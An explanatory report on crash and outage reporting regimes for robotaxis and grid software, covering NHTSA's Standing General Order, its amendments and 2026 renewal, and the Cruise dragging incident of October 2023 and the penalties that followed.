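# Incident Reporting and Routes of Appeal for Autonomous Vehicles and AI-Controlled Infrastructure

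## Incidents, reports and appeals: the basic terms

Incident reporting means notifying an outside body, usually a government agency, when a technical system has caused harm or could have. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done it for decades. In the United States, carmakers and robotaxi companies have had to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and electricity companies report large outages under separate rules. In an appeal, someone harmed by a decision asks a person with the power to change it to reconsider it. A company can meet all its reporting duties without giving the people it harmed anyone to appeal to.

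Suppose a robotaxi in an American city turns across a cycle lane and knocks down a cyclist, who goes to hospital with a broken collarbone. The company running the car holds nearly all the evidence, including the camera footage, the sensor recordings and the log of what the software detected and when it braked. If the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has named the company in its crash-reporting order, the company must file a report within five days of learning of the crash. An analyst at the agency reads the report and judges whether the crash deserves an investigation. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that most reviews take about 15 minutes. The cyclist can ask the company or its insurer for money, and can sue. The cyclist can also write to NHTSA, which considers consumer complaints as well as company reports when deciding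 what to investigate, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Neither a claim nor a letter obliges anyone to reconsider whether the car should be making that turn.

Suppose that the software controlling a local electricity network misreads a sensor on a winter evening and disconnects a street of forty houses. A resident falls on the dark stairs. The network company has the switching log and the load readings, while the resident knows roughly when the power went out and may not know that software was involved. Whether anyone must report the event depends on the country, but reporting thresholds for electricity are commonly based on the number of customers cut off or the load lost, and forty houses are unlikely to reach them. In that case, the company's engineers may be the only people who ever read the log. If the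 event crosses the threshold, the report goes to an energy regulator or ministry. The resident can ask the company for reconnection and compensation, and can complain to the regulator or ombudsman that handles utility disputes.

### Who is involved, and what counts

The *operator* is the company that runs the system, whether or not it built it. In this report, that is the robotaxi firm or the network company. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), distinguishes operators from manufacturers and puts duties on both, but recognizes that one company may be both. A *non-operator* is anyone the system affects who does not run it: a paying passenger, a cyclist, a household without power, a fire crew stuck behind a stopped car, or the city responsible for the street.

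An *incident* is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm, disruption or a breach of a safety rule. A system can contribute to a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and causes the van behind it to hit a parked car, NHTSA counts the robotaxi as involved in the crash.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, uses a broader definition of an incident that includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study the paper cites, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that collects only harmful events misses most of the incidents it could learn from. Under the narrower definition, a near miss still counts if the system broke a safety rule, as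 when a driverless car runs a red light at an empty junction.

A *reportable incident* is one that meets a legal threshold and so must be reported to an authority. Many incidents may not qualify. For example, a robotaxi that stops in a junction and delays an ambulance has caused an incident in the ordinary sense, but NHTSA's order covers crashes, which require a physical impact.

Thresholds also vary with the kind of automation, which is usually classified on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Level 2 driver assistance* steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises throughout. An *automated driving system* (ADS), which covers Levels 3 to 5, does the whole driving task. A Level 3 system works only within set conditions and needs a human ready to take over when it signals. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi with nobody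 at the wheel, also works only within set conditions but doesn't need a human on standby. A Level 5 system has no such limits. The level also affects what can be known after a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that an ADS typically records and transmits a great deal of data, whereas most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

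### Complaints and appeals

A *complaint* is information that someone gives to an authority that does not have to decide the matter for them. An *appeal* is a request that obliges someone who can change a decision, or its consequences, to reconsider it and answer. Even a forty-page letter with photographs is a complaint if the agency may file it without taking further action.

Inspectors and certifiers use "appeal" and "complaint" more narrowly, distinguishing them partly by who can make them. Under the international standard that the testing company TÜV Rheinland quotes in *Complaints and Appeals*, an appeal can come only from the person or organization under assessment, or from whoever supplied the object under assessment. Anyone can make a complaint, which the entry *complaint* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical engineering terms, defines as an "expression of dissatisfaction,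 other than appeal". A robotaxi's maker could therefore appeal if an inspection body failed the vehicle, but the cyclist could only complain if it passed. European Accreditation's *Definition of appeal* (2012), a ruling on the wording of the inspection standard, loosened this slightly by also allowing appeals from the "party directly affected by the decision" or the party that paid for the inspection. The ruling answered a question about clients who do not own the item they send for inspection, so it may not cover the cyclist. Anyone could have an appeal in the broader sense, which rests on the duty to reconsider and answer, though the law may not give bystanders one.

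Compensation differs from an appeal because it makes up for a loss without changing the decision. The robotaxi company can pay the hospital bill in full while its cars keep taking the same turn in the same way.

An explanation is not an appeal either. Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text, which entitles the person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. The article's first paragraph does not require the organization to change its decision. An explanation can help someone who has a further right to contest the decision, since that is hard to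 do without knowing how the organization reached it. The resident in the dark street would not have even this right to an explanation. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that it does not extend to systems that serve as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Someone who requests enforcement asks an authority to act against the company, for example by ordering a recall or imposing a fine. According to Steptoe, the AI Act allows anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the law to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. Such a request can do more for public safety than any single appeal, but the person who made it may get nothing for themselves even if it succeeds.

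American federal agencies are subject to a different rule when they use AI themselves. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, by the law firm Hunton, summarizes a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that requires agencies to offer "remedies or appeals" to individuals affected by AI-enabled decisions. The memorandum does not cover robotaxi companies or private utilities.

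### The parts of a reporting regime

Any reporting regime, whether for cars, dams or pesticides, must specify who has to report, which events they must report and how soon, what the report must contain, who may see it, and what happens to those who fail to report.

The range of people and organizations that report incidents can be narrow or broad. NHTSA's order binds 106 named companies and no individual drivers. Pesticide reporting in the United States, which Wei and Heim describe as an enormous web, includes farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, laboratories and most state governments, because any of them may know about a poisoning. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, distinguishes three channels. Mandatory reporting binds organizations by regulation, voluntary reporting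 invites individuals and groups to report, and citizen reporting draws on the public, journalists and watchdogs. A regime with only the mandatory channel depends on what the companies know and how they describe it.

Lawmakers can define the event that must be reported by its outcome (a death, a hospital visit), by what the system did, or by the rule it broke. If the threshold is too low, the agency will receive too many trivial reports. If the definition leaves a gap, companies will use it to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%.

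A reporting deadline may run from the event or from when the company learns of it. The second rule gives more time to companies with poor data collection. NHTSA counts from notice, but defines notice broadly enough to include a news story, a lawsuit or an unverified allegation. It wants reports while the evidence is fresh, although early reports are often incomplete. Regulators commonly address this by requiring companies to file a short first report and correct it later.

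Most incident report forms have fixed fields for details such as the place, the injuries and whether the automation was on. They also include a free-text account of what happened. The company involved in the accident usually writes this account itself.

Access to incident reports ranges from the agency alone to the general public. Many American regimes publish reports after removing personal details and business secrets, which can make it hard for the people involved to find their own case. In the public files that NHTSA releases, for example, the date of a crash appears only as a month and year. A cyclist involved in a crash would have to identify it from the company's name and the description, if the company has not claimed the description as confidential.

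Failing to report an incident normally brings a fine, but aviation shows that protecting people who report can also work. Pilots and other staff send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator, with some exceptions, may not use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. This approach does not transfer easily, though. When the railroad regulator copied it, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, according to Wei and Heim.

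### Three uses of the same reports

People use incident reports to find defects, assign responsibility and estimate reliability. Each use requires different information, and a reporting regime that works well for finding defects may work badly for the other two.

When reports are used to find defects, speed and breadth matter more than certainty. A single odd crash may prompt an engineer to look for others like it, and the agency can resolve a false alarm in a few minutes or with a follow-up letter. NHTSA based its order on this reasoning. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism", deliberately accepts unverified allegations, and in 2026 rejected suggestions to verify reports independently because that would delay them.

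An initial report is not enough to assign responsibility, because no one has tested its facts and it lacks the injured person's version. Lawmakers sometimes state this limit explicitly so that people keep reporting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects reports of harm from medical devices, explains in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that filing a report does not mean a company admits that its device caused harm. Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both learning and accountability, since people who expect punishment report less. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. But such protection disadvantages injured people, who may need those reports.

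There is some evidence that incident reports and claims cover different events. The hospital study *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* compared the two and found only weak overlap. Hospital staff report on their own work, so the study offers little evidence of how closely a robotaxi company's crash reports would match the claims against it. But it is a reason not to treat a file of incident reports as a list of people with grievances.

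Estimating reliability requires a rate, the number of incidents divided by the *exposure*, which is the amount of use in which they could have happened. If one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 in 1 million, the first has 2 crashes per million miles and the second has 10. The count must also be accurate. A carmaker that learns of only half its reportable crashes will appear twice as safe as it is, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes simply because it hears of more. In the hospital study, incident reports rose while malpractice claims fell, which the study attributes partly to staff getting into the habit of reporting.

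The FDA tells readers not to use its device reports to calculate rates or make comparisons, citing underreporting and the lack of information on how often people use each device. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, raised the same objection to the crash data in its comments on the order, arguing that figures without vehicle numbers or mileage cannot support valid statistical comparison. The association has an interest in making this argument, but NHTSA agrees with it about the missing mileage. In 2026 the agency still declined to add mileage to the order, saying that this would change the program's focus and burden. It also said it can get the figure from a company during an investigation, though cyclists and cities that rely on the public file cannot.

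## The US federal order on reporting automated-vehicle crashes

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021 because it had been learning of automated-vehicle crashes late and inconsistently, depending on the manufacturer. It has amended the order three times. The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, keeps the original design but gives companies more time to report and no longer requires them to report some crashes.

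### Legal basis and the companies bound

NHTSA issued the order, which is not a regulation, under a clause in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that lets the agency require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The Act also requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, and NHTSA uses the reports to check whether they do. Driving software counts as motor vehicle equipment, so the Act covers it.

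A company's duty to report begins when NHTSA serves it with the order. The service list includes carmakers such as Ford, Toyota, Tesla, Ferrari and McLaren, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox, truck developers such as Aurora, shuttle operators, and suppliers such as NVIDIA and Bosch. A start-up that NHTSA has not yet named has no duty to report under the order, however many cars it has on the road. NHTSA has told a few named companies that they can stop reporting because they are not currently doing relevant work.

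### Which crashes qualify

A reportable crash must involve a physical impact on a publicly accessible road in the United States, and it must cause or allegedly cause property damage, injury or death. If hard braking breaks a passenger's tooth but there is no impact, the incident is not reportable as a crash.

The automation must also have been engaged at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A failed attempt to switch the system on in that period also counts. A company therefore can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system handed back control, or the driver took over, just before the impact. NHTSA justifies the 30 seconds by citing the time a handover takes and "mode confusion", in which a driver is unsure whether they or the car is driving.

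Finally, the company must report a crash only if it has notice of it, and an unverified allegation from any source counts as notice. The one exception is a crash the company knows about only from another company's report under the order, which it doesn't have to report unless it has something materially different to add.

A crash that meets these conditions goes on the five-day track if it results in any of the following:

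- a death
- the transport of any person to a hospital for medical treatment
- a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user, which means anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels
- the deployment of an air bag
- the towing of a vehicle, if the reporting company's vehicle has an ADS

The air bag deployment, tow or injury can involve any vehicle in the crash. The company has five calendar days from notice to report the crash, with no extension for weekends or holidays.

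The monthly track applies only to ADS vehicles, and only to crashes with property damage that are not on the five-day track. Reports are due by the 15th of the month after the company receives notice of the crash. The company must report a crash if it can reasonably expect the damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects $1,000 or less, it must still report if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. The $1,000 threshold therefore matters only when another vehicle was involved and the ADS vehicle struck nothing, usually because the other vehicle drove into it.

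### Three invented crashes

A robotaxi is waiting at a red light when a pickup rolls into its rear bumper. Nobody is hurt and both vehicles drive away. The company does not have to report the crash if it expects the repair to cost $600, but it must file a monthly report if it expects the repair to cost $1,400. If the robotaxi had rolled into the pickup instead, the company would have to report the crash even if the only damage were a $50 scratch.

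In the second crash, a driver on a freeway is using Level 2 driver assistance when the car drifts into a concrete barrier. The air bags do not deploy and the driver is unhurt, but the front axle breaks and a truck tows the car away. The repair costs $15,000. The carmaker does not have to report the crash, because a tow puts a crash on the five-day track only if the vehicle has an ADS, and the monthly track does not cover Level 2 cars. If the car had been a robotaxi, its operator would have had five days to report the crash. Before June 2025, the carmaker would have had to report the Level 2 crash too.

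In the third crash, on March 2, 2026, a driver switches off a Level 2 system and, 20 seconds later, clips a cyclist, who is bruised but declines an ambulance. The carmaker receives no data from the car. On April 14 it gets a letter from the cyclist's lawyer, which quotes the driver as saying that the car had been steering itself until just before the impact. The crash qualifies, even without a serious injury, because a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user within 30 seconds of the system's use. The report is due on April 19, a Sunday. If the lawyer had not mentioned the automation, the carmaker might never have had reason to report the crash.

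### Updates, penalties and confidentiality

If a company learns something materially new about a crash on the five-day track, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month, but only if the information affects one of nine items. These include the severity of injuries, whether the automation was engaged, the vehicle's movement before the crash and the written narrative. The company can file what it knows and doesn't have to look for more facts.

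A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a total of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. If each missing report counted as one violation and NHTSA sought the maximum, a company with 100 unfiled reports would reach the cap in 50 days. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can sue to force an answer. At least one robotaxi company, Cruise, has paid penalties over a false report, which concerned a collision in October 2023.

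NHTSA publishes the reports but lets companies claim three items as confidential business information under 49 CFR Part 512: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. The company ticks a box beside each item and, in the narrative, puts brackets around the words it wants to withhold. It also emails the agency's chief counsel a letter justifying the claim, a certificate, and redacted and unredacted versions of the report. If the company ticks the box for the narrative but omits the brackets, its claim is invalid for the entire narrative.

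For every other item, the order warns companies that NHTSA intends to publish the information and gives "no assurance" of confidentiality. NHTSA refuses that assurance in advance to make later claims of confidentiality harder. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which the order cites, the Supreme Court held that business information is exempt from disclosure if its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. For the three excepted items, the agency withholds the text until its chief counsel has ruled on the company's claim, so any delay favors the company. Tesla has drawn criticism for redacting the narrative, because it is the only place where readers can learn how a crash unfolded.

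### From a report to a recall

Companies submit the reports through a web portal, and NHTSA staff read them alongside police reports, news stories and complaints from vehicle owners. Most reports lead to no further action. If a crash looks unusual or resembles others, the agency can ask the company for more data, send a team to do a Special Crash Investigation, or open a defect investigation. A defect investigation normally begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency gathers information from the manufacturer and looks for similar events. It may then move to an engineering analysis, which involves more detailed study and testing.

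The company can end the process at any point by announcing a recall. It must do so if it concludes that its vehicle has a safety defect, whether or not anyone is investigating. If the company resists, NHTSA can make a formal finding and order a recall, but the agency must first hear the company's arguments. For an automated vehicle, the remedy is often an over-the-air software update.

An injured person can start the process with a letter or lawsuit, either of which gives the company notice. The order gives them no further role. The company does not have to interview them, send them its report or tell them it has filed one, and they have no right under the order to correct the narrative. NHTSA does not have to tell them what it decided. Outside the order, they can send NHTSA a complaint or petition it for a defect investigation, and the Safety Act lets any interested person present views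 before a formal defect finding. Few investigations reach a formal finding, because companies usually recall the vehicles first.

### What changed between 2021 and 2025

The first version, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), went to 108 companies and gave them one day to report any serious crash. Six weeks later, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced it without changing the substance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was the first to relax the requirements. It extended the deadline to five days for crashes that involved only a tow or an air bag deployment.

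| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital transport | One day | One day | Five days |
| Vulnerable road user | One day if involved | One day if involved | Five days if struck |
| Air bag deployment only | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Tow only, ADS | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Tow only, Level 2 | One day | Five days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if they meet the property-damage test |
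| Month without news | Report confirming this | Report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies involved | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

In early 2025 there was speculation that the new administration would repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA kept the order but cut the paperwork. It explained its reasons in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed with the White House budget office in 2026.

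The one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Little is lost if a report arrives later but still before the agency would have read it. Companies had also argued that haste made the reports less accurate. NHTSA added that most companies call or write to the agency immediately after a particularly noteworthy crash. This last reason is the weakest, because it relies on the goodwill of the companies the order is meant to supervise, and not all of them make that contact.

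NHTSA ended duplicate reporting because second reports of the same crash added little and sometimes confused its staff, who could not always tell that the crash had already been reported. The drawback is that readers may no longer have two accounts to compare. A vehicle's operator and its software developer both used to have to report, but now one can rely on the other's report unless it has materially different information, and it judges for itself whether it does.

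The agency dropped the ten-day updates and the monthly reports in which companies confirmed they had nothing to report, describing both as procedural burdens that added no new information. But a company could be penalized if its monthly confirmation was false. Under the current rules, an outsider can't tell a company with no crashes from one that has failed to report them.

NHTSA says it set the $1,000 test because minor collisions rarely give it anything to act on and because it wanted to filter out cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS vehicle. It accepts that a stationary vehicle can contribute to a crash, and it still receives reports of the serious ones. But if a robotaxi has a fault that makes it stop abruptly where no human driver would, the test will hide some of the evidence, because other vehicles may repeatedly hit it from behind without causing enough damage for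 its operator to have to report the collisions.

NHTSA says it treats crashes in which a vehicle using Level 2 driver assistance is towed differently because an automated driving system (ADS) has more control over the driving and so warrants more oversight. It also says it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations.

### How many reports NHTSA expects

Federal agencies must estimate the burden of any form they require companies to fill in, so NHTSA has published estimates of how many reports it will receive each year. These estimates are for budgeting paperwork and are not counts of crashes.

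NHTSA expects an average of about 110 reporting companies a year, slightly more than it names now. It expects 5,425 ADS crash reports (2,810 on the five-day track and 2,615 on the monthly track), 3,704 initial reports of Level 2 crashes, and 445 updates, for a total of 9,574. The agency first called the Level 2 figure a high-end estimate, then said in May 2026 that it matched the reports coming in.

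The small number of robotaxis and other ADS vehicles produce more reports than the millions of cars with Level 2 systems, partly because the monthly reporting track doesn't apply to Level 2 cars. The rest of the difference may have more to do with ADS operators having better data than with safety.

Each report takes an estimated two hours, including an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes of a lawyer's. That adds up to 19,208 hours a year across the industry, or about $2.4 million in labor, compared with an estimated 31,319 hours under the previous version of the order.

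### The 2026 consultation

These estimates were part of an application to continue the order. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs the budget office's approval to collect information from the public, and the office had last approved the order's reporting requirements in March 2023, for three years. On March 4, 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on a renewal. The agency received 14, four of them from the same person. Most supported renewal but requested changes. The association of state motor vehicle administrators, AAMVA, called the order NHTSA's primary structured way of receiving timely, mandatory data on these systems.

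Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing and advocacy organization, argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential, and asked NHTSA to tighten the rules on redacting narratives. It also asked for a stricter definition of notice, citing Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that was in use in two fatal crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, found that Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the data link to transmit information about crashes. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of one in Philadelphia when the Board's investigators contacted the company a month after that crash. Consumer Reports proposed that a company able to receive data from its vehicles should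 have a duty to identify and report crashes.

NHTSA replied that its definition of notice is not limited to data sent by the car. This is true but does not answer Ford's objection, which concerned a company that had not arranged to receive crash information. The definition only covers what a company must do once it has the information. The current order gives carmakers little reason to improve crash detection, because better detection would add to their reporting work.

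The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) wanted less reporting. It objected to continuing the order in its current form and asked NHTSA to

- end reporting for Level 2 systems
- exclude minor property damage from the definition of a crash
- shorten the engagement window from 30 seconds to five, in line with an international regulation used in Europe
- allow five business days instead of five calendar days

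The alliance's main argument was that NHTSA's estimates leave out the work of checking every crash a carmaker hears of to find out whether it is reportable. Under a separate reporting program, manufacturers had submitted about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. Level 2 features were in about a quarter of new vehicles in the 2021 model year and, by the alliance's figures, in about half by 2025. The alliance argued that a duty covering most new cars should go through the public process for making regulations. It also pointed out that a small dent in a car full of sensors can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair, which suggests that the new threshold filters out fewer crashes than its wording implies.

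The alliance is probably right that checking takes more time than filing. Its claim that NHTSA could do without Level 2 reports because it has other sources is less convincing. The agency's older early-warning program, one of the sources the alliance had in mind, collects data quarterly, covers deaths and injuries only if someone has made a claim, and does not show whether a car had driver assistance. NHTSA also said it had used Level 2 reports in many investigations. It kept the 30-second window partly to keep new figures comparable with old ones. It said companies worried about weekends could file early.

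On May 26, 2026, the agency announced that it would leave the order unchanged. It said the order struck an appropriate balance, and that most of the proposals would add to the burden, require a costly overhaul of the reporting system or change the order's purpose. It refused to collect reports of near misses on these grounds. It also said federal law prevents it from giving redacted information even to state governments.

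### Rules in preparation

The current order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, which would go through the public process that the alliance wants. According to Sidley, the proposal will largely write the existing order into regulation but may widen its scope. NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window as part of that work.

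A separate NHTSA project concerns how automated vehicles drive. In an interview published by Claims Journal in July 2026 (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for these vehicles and tests to measure them. He hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda listed the project at its earliest stage, with a first request for public comment planned for October 2026. The project is also meant to identify ways of tracking safety outcomes, so it could eventually supply some of the context that the crash reports lack.

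Morrison also called on companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews, a problem that mostly falls outside the crash-reporting order. In September 2026 the National Association of City Transportation Officials addressed the needs of first responders in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), which presented the cities' recommendations for NHTSA's wider policy on automated vehicles.

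## The Cruise collision of October 2023

In October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), sent NHTSA a written report on the most serious collision in the company's history. The report left out that the car had dragged a woman along the street. Much of what happened inside the company is public because Cruise commissioned two investigations, released them, and filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report omits much of the technical detail as confidential. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but none of the officials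 they had briefed.

### The impact and the dragging

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light in downtown San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

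The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before the impact, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It finally stopped about nine seconds after the impact.

Exponent found that the car could have avoided her only if it had braked no later than the moment she landed. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. The software still contributed to the impact. It correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan and checked whether either would cross the car's path, but did not consider that they might collide with each other. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by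 how much.

The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over, partly according to which side of the car had been hit. It inferred the side from the last laser tracking data before contact. By then the woman was on the ground, and the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore classified a frontal collision as a side collision and directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it moved off to find another place to stop.

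The software had trouble recognizing her as a person, but this didn't affect its choice, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs throughout the dragging, but the software didn't track them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software mistook for a fault. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel, it could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block.

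Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. A comparison with human drivers that ended at the impact would miss the car's worst failure. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update, which it said would have kept the car stationary after the collision.

### What Cruise knew and what it disclosed

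A Cruise contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, and saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, the company's director of systems integrity wrote in a 77-member internal chat channel that the car appeared to have moved after hitting the woman. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second video of the whole event from nine of the car's cameras.

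Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car for the entire collision and didn't mention the Nissan. Before most of the company knew of the dragging, its press team had drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". At a 6:45 a.m. meeting, senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the company's public account. Staff kept giving reporters the false statement well into the afternoon, along with a 21-second clip that did not show the dragging. *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6, after hearing about it from the president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

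Cruise planned to be more open with officials. Its staff would play them the full video and answer any questions, which several employees described as letting the video speak for itself. Nobody planned to mention the dragging unless an official asked.

Cruise briefed NHTSA at 10:30 a.m. While preparing, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". During the call, the presenter's home internet connection failed and the video cut out before the dragging, and nobody described the missing part. Cruise uploaded the full video at 1:40 p.m., after the agency sent an upload link.

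At 2:37 p.m. Cruise filed the written report, which was then due within a day. NHTSA asked on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the narrative ended with the impact. The paralegal who drafted it later said he hadn't known of the dragging. The deputy general counsel was one of two people who had to approve it. Some employees told Quinn Emanuel they thought the report only had to notify NHTSA of the collision itself. The law firm rejected this reading because NHTSA had explicitly asked for post-crash details.

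Cruise briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, at 11:30 a.m. Accounts differ on whether Cruise played the full video. Most of the Cruise staff present said they had, with interruptions, but one, like the DMV, recalled that they had not. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video, but that the officials may well have been unable to see the end. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended at the first stop, and the department learned of the second movement from another government agency. It did not receive the full video until October 13. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. Two interviewees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard secondhand that an employee at the briefing was relieved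 that the officials had missed the dragging.

On the morning of the briefing, Cruise had emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that did not mention the dragging either. California did not require a fuller written account because its crash form for automated vehicles applied only to cars with testing permits. This car was operating under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service. The state extended the reporting requirement to cars with deployment permits in 2026.

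San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials met Cruise at 3:30 p.m. This time the video played properly. They watched it up to half a dozen times, and when one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, a Cruise employee confirmed that it was. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing the full video for the first time.

That day, a Cruise employee texted and called the Public Utilities Commission but did not mention the dragging, and the commission received no briefing. He said he had offered to show the commission's analyst the video and she had declined. She denied in a sworn statement that he had offered, but internal messages from later in October support his version. The commission requested information on October 5, and Cruise sent the video on October 19, the last day allowed. In its written answer, Cruise said that the car had pulled out of its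 lane, but not that the woman was underneath it.

NHTSA also required an update after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the crash or the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, but the paralegal thought the answer covered the crash too. He filed a report saying there were no updates, and no lawyer reviewed it. Cruise first disclosed the dragging in a written crash report on November 3, after urging from GM and a month after NHTSA received the video.

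### The suspension and the fines

On October 16, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. According to its closing summary, the agency was responding to two crashes that Cruise had reported under the federal order and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*. Within days the company paused driverless operations everywhere. It never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026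 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). GM later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Permits suspended, no fine |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000. The fines came to about $2.1 million, so the lost permits probably hurt the company far more.

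NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement with Cruise, also required the company to submit a plan for improving its crash reports. For at least two years, Cruise had to report regularly on its software updates, known traffic violations and miles driven in each zip code. These reports gave NHTSA mileage figures that the agency does not collect under its general crash-reporting order.

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a deferred prosecution agreement. The office can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to set up a safety compliance program and submit annual reports.

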